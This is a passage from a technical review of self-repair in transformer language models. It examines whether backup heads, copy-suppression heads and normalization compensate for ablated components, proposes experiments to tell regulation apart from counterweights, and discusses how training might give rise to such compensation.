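Rushing and Nanda suggest three precautions that each help with part of the problem: avoiding zero ablation, freezing LayerNorm, and using path patching. Mean and resample ablation usually change the size of the stream less than zero ablation does, but they still change it on most of the selected tokens, as the last-layer results show. Freezing LayerNorm removes the rescaling, but later components then read a vector of nonstandard size, which is itself an unusual input. Path patching limits how many components receive the replacement, but those components still receive an unnatural mixture.

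Another approach is to choose a replacement that conflicts as little as possible with the rest of the text. On the indirect-object task, this can be the head's output on the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson regard this as probably the best of the earlier methods, but it only works for tasks where such matched sentences exist. They also ranked the model's components by importance using other replacements, and compared each ranking with the one from matched sentences. Zero ablation agreed least, with a rank correlation of 0.590. Mean and resample ablation reached about 0.83, and optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search for the least harmful constant, reached 0.907.

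*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, searches for this constant by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. By definition, no replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant. The replacement itself may still do some harm, because every possible constant might give later layers false information about the text.

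The method has a further drawback for studying self-repair because the search measures damage at the model's output, after later components have reacted. It can therefore select a constant that triggers more compensation over one that only looks neutral. A head would still appear unimportant if the rest of the model could fully compensate for its removal.

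## Tests that separate regulation from the other explanations

Where normalization does not explain the repair, it could come from regulation, spare heads, or lifted suppression. None of the studies so far was designed to run the four tests for regulation, but their results are relevant to each one.

### Is the response graded?

A regulator's correction should grow with the deviation, and the measured responses do. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted and the even steps that Gong and colleagues measured are both evidence against a switch that turns on only when the signal fails, at least on average across prompts.

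The measurements don't count against regulation, because a regulator and a counterweight fit them equally well. A proportional regulator's correction, *k*(*s* − *x*), has the same form as the dose law, with own = *ks* and gain = −*k*.

Strengthening the signal above its normal level would test how heads respond to an excess, which weakening it can't do. A spare head that only covers for a missing one should do nothing extra, whereas a regulator and a counterweight should both push against the excess. Ahmad and colleagues used doses from +1 down to −7, so none exceeded the normal level. The nearest evidence comes from other components. Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output and found that the next layer opposed it more. Rushing and Nanda studied a self-repressing head that wrote less when they fed it more of its own output.

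### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a standing influence that exists before any ablation. Both descriptions can be true of the same component. Suppose its own value is 1 and its gain is −1:

| Dose | Contribution |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 1 |

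Ablating this component in the intact model has no effect, but ablating it once the signal is gone lowers performance by 1. The component looks dormant in the intact model because the signal is suppressing it. The perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof has exactly this form, so it would respond to even a slight weakening of the primary heads.

Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B is close to this pattern. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line with an own value of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093, which gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 with the core's signal removed.

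The two accounts still predict different behavior near the normal level. A component that is dormant in the stricter sense would not respond to a small loss of signal. In GPT-2 Small, removing the first quarter of the name movers' output produced about a quarter of the backups' total rise, so the backups as a group are not dormant in this sense.

### Interaction effects in patching

The influence of one head on another also distorts ordinary experiments on single heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of measuring a head's effect. One replaces its output in a run on the normal sentence with its output on an altered sentence, and records the loss. The other puts its normal output into a run on the altered sentence and records the gain. The difference is the interaction:

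interaction = loss in the normal run − gain in the altered run

The interaction is zero if the head's contribution and everything that bypasses the head add up at the output. Across 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences, where the altered sentence had three unrelated names, restoring the output of name mover 9.9 in the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Removing it from the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. The interaction was therefore about −2.28, so the two contributions don't add up for this head.

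The simple formulas for a counterweight and a regulator both predict equal numbers here, because each adds the head's contribution to a separate term for the rest of the model. To explain the difference, their gain would have to depend on the text. A likely reason for the difference is that the altered sentence doesn't contain "Mary", though Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not give this explanation. The negative heads then have no "Mary" to attend back to and the backups have none to copy, so neither can offset what 9.9 writes. If that is right, the 2.28 is roughly the amount of self-repair for 9.9 in the normal sentence. The same explanation would account for some of the scatter on ordinary text, since copy suppression can compensate only when the predicted token has already appeared.

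Five of the eight backups have a negative interaction, as one might expect of heads that stand in for others, but the sign doesn't show which heads respond to which. To see whether they stand in for the name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's ablation effect changed after ablating all three name movers. The table compares their results with the gains from the dose study, which varied only heads 9.6 and 9.9.

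| Head | Change in its effect after the name movers are ablated | Gain in the dose study |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative) | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | +0.03 | comes too early |
| 10.1 | +0.02 | −0.004 (not reliable) |
| 9.0 | +0.01 | comes too early |
| 10.10 | −0.02 | −0.018 |

The two methods agree on the three heads that respond most. Head 9.7 comes too early in the model to respond to the name movers, so its change of 0.03 must arise later on. Changes of that size in other heads therefore aren't evidence of a response. By that standard, 10.1 and 10.10 don't respond, although they resemble name movers most closely. The backups that respond strongly are 10.2, which copies both names in the intact model, and 11.2, which mostly copies "John". Ablating 11.2 improves the answer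 by 0.36 in the intact model but worsens it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated.

Head 10.7's effect also changes sign, from 1.25 against the right name to 0.27 in favor of it. If the head were only suppressing "Mary" less, its effect could rise no higher than zero. It may now be suppressing "John" more than "Mary", which would still be copy suppression.

MLPs also interact in this way. When GPT-2 Small had to complete a span of years with a later year, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11. Each MLP matters more when the other is ablated, as with the name movers and their backups.

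### Does any disturbance produce it?

The backups seem to respond to the loss of particular heads. When Gong and colleagues ablated different sets of heads and caused similar damage, the known backups did not stand out from other heads (AUC 0.40).

This result could be consistent with regulation for several reasons, besides the possibility that these sets caused a smaller initial loss. The sets matched the name movers in average depth, so some heads in a set could come too late in the model to affect the backups. Other sets may have disrupted the information about which name is right, which a regulator would need to correct the output. The score also measures only whether the same eight heads gain importance, but a model could correct different damage with different heads. None of these explanations has been established, but they make the control better evidence about these eight heads than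 about regulation in general.

The query experiments by McDougall and colleagues avoid most of these problems because they changed the signal itself. Most backup heads respond to something other than the "Mary" direction, so they would probably not compensate if the "Mary" logit fell for another reason.

The remaining heads also fail to compensate when the damage is severe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the whole 26-head circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A general mechanism for correcting the answer should have made these heads more helpful. However, ablating the circuit also removes the backup heads and the heads that identify the right name, so such a mechanism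 might have lost the parts it needs.

Copy suppression does much better on this test, because head 10.7 responds to a confident prediction whatever produced it. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of web-text completions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, and the head attended to that token and suppressed it. In one example, the model was about to repeat "Beijing" from earlier in the text, but the next word was "Northeastern". The head also suppresses repetition in sequences of random tokens, where induction heads rather than name movers would make the prediction.

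In the indirect-object circuit, the negative heads also respond to ablations further upstream. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halved the effect of each negative head, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10. This evidence is weaker because 8.6 acts partly through the name movers, so its influence is not independent of theirs.

Copy suppression is therefore closer to feedback than anything the backup heads do. But a counterweight that reads the "Mary" direction would also pass this test, so only a test of the reference value can distinguish such a counterweight from a regulator of the answer.

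### Which variable stays steady?

The most obvious candidate for the regulated quantity is the right answer's lead over its rival. Gupta and colleagues found that after an ablation, this lead usually falls less when later heads are free to respond than when researchers hold them at their normal outputs. However, a counterweight would have the same effect, and the negative heads lower the lead when the model is intact.

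A weak regulator of the lead could produce partial repair, but overcorrection is harder to explain. A proportional correction overshoots only if *k* is above one, and Pythia-410M restored 0.55 logits after losing 0.5, which implies a *k* of 1.1. Several heads could overshoot together even if none does alone, because heads in the same layer don't receive one another's corrections and may each make up for the same loss. If later layers were regulating the lead, they should then remove some of the excess. On the counterweight view, overcorrection means that later components cancel more than the head contributes, so the model does slightly better on that task without the head.

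The negative heads more plausibly steady the model's confidence in a copied token. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability) and on overconfidence. Most heads lower entropy and raise overconfidence, but head 10.7 stands out for doing the opposite. If so, we would expect repair to be partial, since the head removes only part of an excess and removes less when the excess shrinks. The right token's logit may end up too high or too low, because the head responds the same way whether the copied token is right or wrong.

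The model controls the size of the residual stream more tightly than any other variable. The final normalization returns it to a standard value whether a disturbance makes it larger or smaller. Normalization therefore formally passes the tests for regulation better than any attention head does, but it restores no information about the answer. Its effect on a logit doesn't depend on what the ablated head contributed, so when it partially repairs or overcorrects the logit, that is a side effect of keeping the residual stream's size constant.

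### Is there a reference?

Rushing and Nanda suggest that layers reduce the error in a running guess. If so, the reference would have to be an answer that the model computes from the text without relying on the head under test.

The true-or-false experiments contain a partial test of this, although Ahmad and colleagues don't use them that way. At a dose of 0, the core neurons have the same value on a true statement and on its false partner. If a later component depended only on the core, it would also have the same value on both, and swapping one value for the other would change nothing. A nonzero own value therefore means that information about the statement's truth also reaches the component by another route.

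A regulator could use that information as its reference. It would push towards the right verdict when the core's signal was missing, so its own value would be positive and its gain negative. In the published fits, however, 33 of the 52 counterweights have a negative own value, including the four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature. These 33 still push against the right verdict when the core's signal is missing. They appear to oppose evidence of truth from several sources, whereas a regulator would use one source to correct another.

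The other 19 have the signs expected of a regulator, but a spare component that the core suppresses would have them too. Many of their own values are also close to zero. If they all used the normal signal as a reference, they should all stop contributing at a dose of +1. Neuron 4907 in Mistral stops at almost exactly that dose. But two Mistral components with larger own values would stop only at doses of about 3.6 and 5.2, if their lines continued that far.

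In the indirect-object circuit, the most plausible reference signal is the output of the S-inhibition heads, which indicates which name to avoid and doesn't depend on the name movers. A backup head's attention score for "Mary" is a sum that includes a negative term from the name movers once they have copied the name. If the S-inhibition heads add a term that favours "Mary" over "John", the sum compares which name should be copied with what the name movers have already copied. This is inferred from the known mechanism, not measured, but it is the best case for regulation in this circuit. Even then, the backups would be regulating the copying of the name and not the answer, since most of them don't respond to the logit direction of "Mary".

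To show that the backups compare the S-inhibition signal with the name movers' signal, an experiment would have to vary the two separately and check whether the backups' response depends on the mismatch between them. Reversing the S-inhibition signal alone would not be enough, because the backups would probably start to copy "John", but so would any spare name movers that read the same signal.

Copy suppression doesn't require this kind of reference. Head 10.7 pushes down whichever copied token the model is predicting, whether or not that token is the right answer.

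### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would disturb the same output by equal amounts through unrelated routes. In GPT-2 Small, a researcher could take the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the residual stream after layer 9, where the last two layers can still read it. The steps would be:

1. Fix every LayerNorm scale at its value in the intact run.
2. Change the lead by set amounts, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1 logit in each direction, with later components frozen to calibrate each dose.
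3. Produce each change in several ways: by scaling name movers 9.6 and 9.9, by altering an earlier MLP's output, and by adding a vector along the direction that separates the two names.
4. Unfreeze the later components and record how each one's direct effect changes on every prompt, since averages can hide thresholds.
5. Repeat with random vectors of the same length, to measure the response to an unnatural input as such.

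The explanations predict different results:

| Change after layer 9 | Backups that follow the name movers' signal | Copy suppression | Regulator of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers scaled down | support "Mary" more | opposes "Mary" less | supports "Mary" more |
| Same loss of lead from an added vector | no change | opposes "Mary" less | supports "Mary" more, by the same amount |
| Lead unchanged, but the rest of the name movers' signal removed | support "Mary" more | little change | no change |
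| Lead raised above normal by an added vector | no change | opposes "Mary" more | pushes "Mary" down |

The query experiments by McDougall and colleagues already cover parts of the last three rows and favour the first two explanations. But they changed only the input to the later heads' queries and did not match the size of the disturbance across routes.

Copy suppression and a regulator of the answer would give similar results in most of these rows, so the researcher would also need to change the reference. One way is to reverse the S-inhibition signal while adding a vector that keeps the lead of "Mary" after layer 9 unchanged. A regulator of the answer should then push towards "John", more strongly the further "Mary" is ahead, and its effect should fall to zero as the lead approaches the new reference. Copy suppression should depend only on the lead. The S-inhibition heads may also directly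 affect the negative heads' attention, so the researcher would have to block that route.

Freezing the LayerNorm scales means later heads receive vectors of slightly unusual size, which is a reason to keep the doses small. The versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm would provide a check, if the same heads still do the same jobs in them.

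## Why training would produce compensation and whether it works outside experiments

A language model has all its heads in normal use, so McGrath and colleagues were surprised that Chinchilla compensates for lost layers. Protecting against damage that never happens in use looks like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda call the reason for self-repair a mystery.

Training changes the weights only in ways that lower the prediction loss on the forward passes that occur during training. If components sometimes fail in those passes, training would favour weights that make up for the failure. Repair would then be a function of those weights, as pumping blood is a function of the heart, and it should work for whatever failures were common in training. Alternatively, training may favour the weights for another reason, and they happen to compensate when a researcher removes a head. Repair would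 then be a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. There would be less reason to expect it to work for all those failures, and it could be strong on one task and absent on another.

### Dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 Small developed backups for its name movers because it was trained with dropout, which sets random internal values to zero. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives GPT-2's dropout rate as 0.1.

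Dropout that zeroes a tenth of individual values would almost never remove a head's whole output, but transformers often apply dropout to attention weights too. If dropout removed a name mover's attention to the right name a tenth of the time during training, the head would regularly lose most of what it copies, and a backup that filled the gap would lower the loss.

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, however, since Chinchilla and the Pythia models compensate despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still add to the effect in GPT-2. Testing this would require models that differ only in dropout.

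Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia for a different purpose, with dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. They then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. An editing method that uses gradients to change the weights succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while a method that edits internal representations worked equally well with or without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to overwrite.

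Independent copies would produce self-repair only if one contributed more when another was missing. They did not look for the copies, but they released their models, so researchers could ablate heads in the Pythia versions with and without dropout and compare the self-repair. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

*Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes a form of dropout closer to ablation, which disables whole heads while a translation model is training. The resulting models lost less performance when researchers later pruned heads, but they also depended less on a few dominant heads. The added robustness may therefore come from spreading the work more evenly across heads, not from heads compensating when others are removed.

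### Heads that lose their role during training

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might sometimes break components, an effect they call "natural dropout". A weight update that improves one behaviour could damage a head that another behaviour relies on. A network that tolerated such failures would do better during training, even if the tolerance were useless afterwards. They stress that this is conjecture.

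Some heads lose their roles during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the heads that Pythia models use to make a verb agree in number with its subject. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 did nearly all of this work early in training but later lost importance as head 13.7 gained it. In every model examined, the three most important heads at step 2,000 differed from those at step 143,000. The leading heads often changed even after performance had stabilized.

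This shows that a behaviour can survive a change in the heads that produce it, but it doesn't show that backup heads were involved. Head 13.7 comes before the two heads it replaced, so it could not have compensated for them within a forward pass. The weights may also have adapted gradually over thousands of training steps. A better test would be to take a checkpoint from just before a head loses its role, ablate that head and check whether later heads already compensate.

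Some evidence also suggests that natural dropout is not enough to cause compensation. Rohweder and colleagues' model, trained on artificial sequences, did not develop compensation between layers, although its weight updates should have caused accidental damage too. Perhaps the task was so simple that this damage barely affected performance, but the result suggests that the training data also matters.

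### Why negative heads form

Copy suppression can lower the loss even when no component has failed. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge", because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose only two next words are possible and the copied one is right 80% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 95%, the average loss is 0.64. Lowering the probability to 80% cuts the average loss to 0.50, although the loss rises whenever the copied word is right. A head that does this will look harmful on a task like indirect object identification, where the copied name is always right.

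Head 10.7 lowers the model's overconfidence, which fits this idea. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence with a score that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, and 1 for a model that is always certain. Two other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, also lowered the score. McDougall and colleagues write that removing 10.7's direct effect turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one, but this contradicts their measurement, and they may have swapped "overconfident" and "underconfident".

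The effect on the loss also looks like hedging. Half of the loss reduction from 10.7 comes from the 5% of completions it affects most, and the head does harm on almost as many completions as it helps. But McDougall and colleagues warn that a head's main benefit in the finished model may not be the reason it formed. They offer two other theories:

- Words that have appeared in a text are more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily. Negative heads would then form to correct this naive copying.
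- GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which by itself tends to make the model repeat the current token. Negative heads might cancel this tendency.

The strongest negative heads found were all in models that share the matrix this way. Pythia doesn't share it, and its negative heads were weaker. But Pythia was also trained without dropout, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

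Studies of training checkpoints give some support to the naive-copying theory. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), name movers appear in Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, around the time the models learn the indirect-object task. Copy suppression heads appear on the same timescale, but their speed and strength vary more. *Copying Before Suppression* identifies 15 suppressing heads in a fully trained 160-million-parameter model and 14 in another, then measures the same heads at earlier checkpoints. Name copying was already harming the models' answers early in training, and the suppressing heads became strongly helpful only later, as the theory predicts. However, choosing heads by their behaviour at the end of training could miss others that suppressed copying earlier and then changed roles.

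Copy suppression can even help with the indirect-object task. In Pythia, both names already have high logits when the signal reaches the suppressing heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that these heads lower the logit of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer.

Copy suppression also formed in the list-sorting model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, where it can't repair anything. During training, one head handled a shrinking range of numbers, then switched to suppressing copied numbers. Training must have favoured the switch for another reason, which the paper identifies as fine adjustment of the copying head's output.

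All this evidence concerns negative heads, and there seems to be no comparable study of when backup heads form. Training might limit copying by backup heads for a similar reason. If every head able to copy "Mary" did so at full strength, the model could become overconfident, so it would help if some heads copied less once others had copied the name. Compensation would also be a by-product under iterative inference, where layers refine a guess. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found are present in base models, so they must form during pretraining, but why they form is unknown.

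### Superposition

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause but do not explain how it would lead to compensation. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap.

Compensation may arise because a head that writes one feature also slightly activates others, and later components learn to subtract this interference. They would subtract less when the head is ablated, which is the pattern called anti-erasure. If so, a component should respond more to the ablation when the features overlap more, but this still needs testing.

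### Recovery from corrupted inputs

In ordinary use, models receive damaged inputs, such as text with typos or missing words, and they often answer correctly anyway. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) investigated whether models repair such damage internally. They trained two small transformers without MLPs to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In the tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, but never the last number. The correct continuation stayed the same.

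They also tested whether recovery depended on particular heads. In one layer at a time, they made some or all of the eight heads attend equally to every token up to the current one. The table shows results for the ten-layer model with zeros as the wrong values. The last column gives the average across the layers changed.

| Numbers replaced | Accuracy with no heads ablated | Accuracy with all heads in one layer ablated |
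|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

If any single layer had been essential, the average in the first row would have fallen to about 85%. Recovery therefore doesn't depend on where the heads of any one layer attend. This is not evidence of self-repair, though, because Garg and Beck did not measure whether other heads changed their output, and the ablated heads still passed on an average of the earlier tokens.

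Other measurements suggest that in successful runs the residual stream never moved far from its uncorrupted state. Garg and Beck compared the residual stream at the final position with its state on the uncorrupted sequence. When the model answered correctly, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.95 through all the layers. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. If later layers were correcting a large error, the similarity should fall and then recover.

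Garg and Beck describe recovery as a two-phase process, based on experiments that restored normal activations at some positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one, but by layers 3 and 4, restoring an intact position had the larger effect. The spread of damage could explain this shift, since attention carries information from corrupted positions to intact ones whether or not any repair occurs.

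They also claim that recovery emerges without any training on corrupted data. The inputs were uncorrupted, but they trained both models with 10% dropout, which randomly disturbs a model's internal activations. The experiment therefore can't show whether recovery would develop without dropout.

Garg and Beck extended the tests to five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words or with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a correct answer as a repair, which is a loose criterion because they left the answer choices intact. One question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together. With half the question replaced by words like "the" and "an", a model could still pick "dry palms" using the remaining words and general knowledge. Garg and Beck acknowledge that such knowledge may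 contribute.

Like self-repair, recovery from a corrupted input preserves the output despite a disturbance, in a single forward pass with fixed weights. But no component has been ablated, so later components have no lost direct effect to make up for. The redundancy may also be in the text, since a few intact numbers can be enough to reveal the rule behind a sequence. Garg and Beck treat self-repair and recovery from corrupted input as related but distinct problems.

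Their ten-layer model tolerated many more errors after they trained it further on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros. Before this fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were wrong. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were wrong, and accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. If component failures had been common in pretraining, compensation might likewise be more complete and consistent than it is on ordinary text.

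### Small changes to activations

Regulation would also require models to counteract small internal disturbances, which occur whenever an input is slightly unusual. Garg and Beck came closest to testing this. They took the difference between the corrupted and normal states at the final position and added a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of it to the normal run. They then compared the change in the correct answer's logit with the change predicted from the gradient.

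With a quarter of the difference, the prediction was accurate both for inputs the models recovered from and for those they failed on. With the full difference, the prediction error was about four to eight times larger for the failures. Small disturbances therefore have roughly proportional effects, while the effects of large ones can be harder to predict.

The prediction's accuracy doesn't show whether later layers dampen the disturbance. The gradient already includes their response, so the prediction would be equally accurate whether they cancelled most of a small change or amplified it. To measure damping, researchers would have to add the same vector with the later layers frozen at their normal outputs and see whether the logit moves further.

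In the pretrained models, a simple classifier could almost always tell corrupted inputs from clean ones using the first layer's output. Later layers therefore receive information that a regulator could use to detect a problem, but this result doesn't show whether they use it to correct anything.
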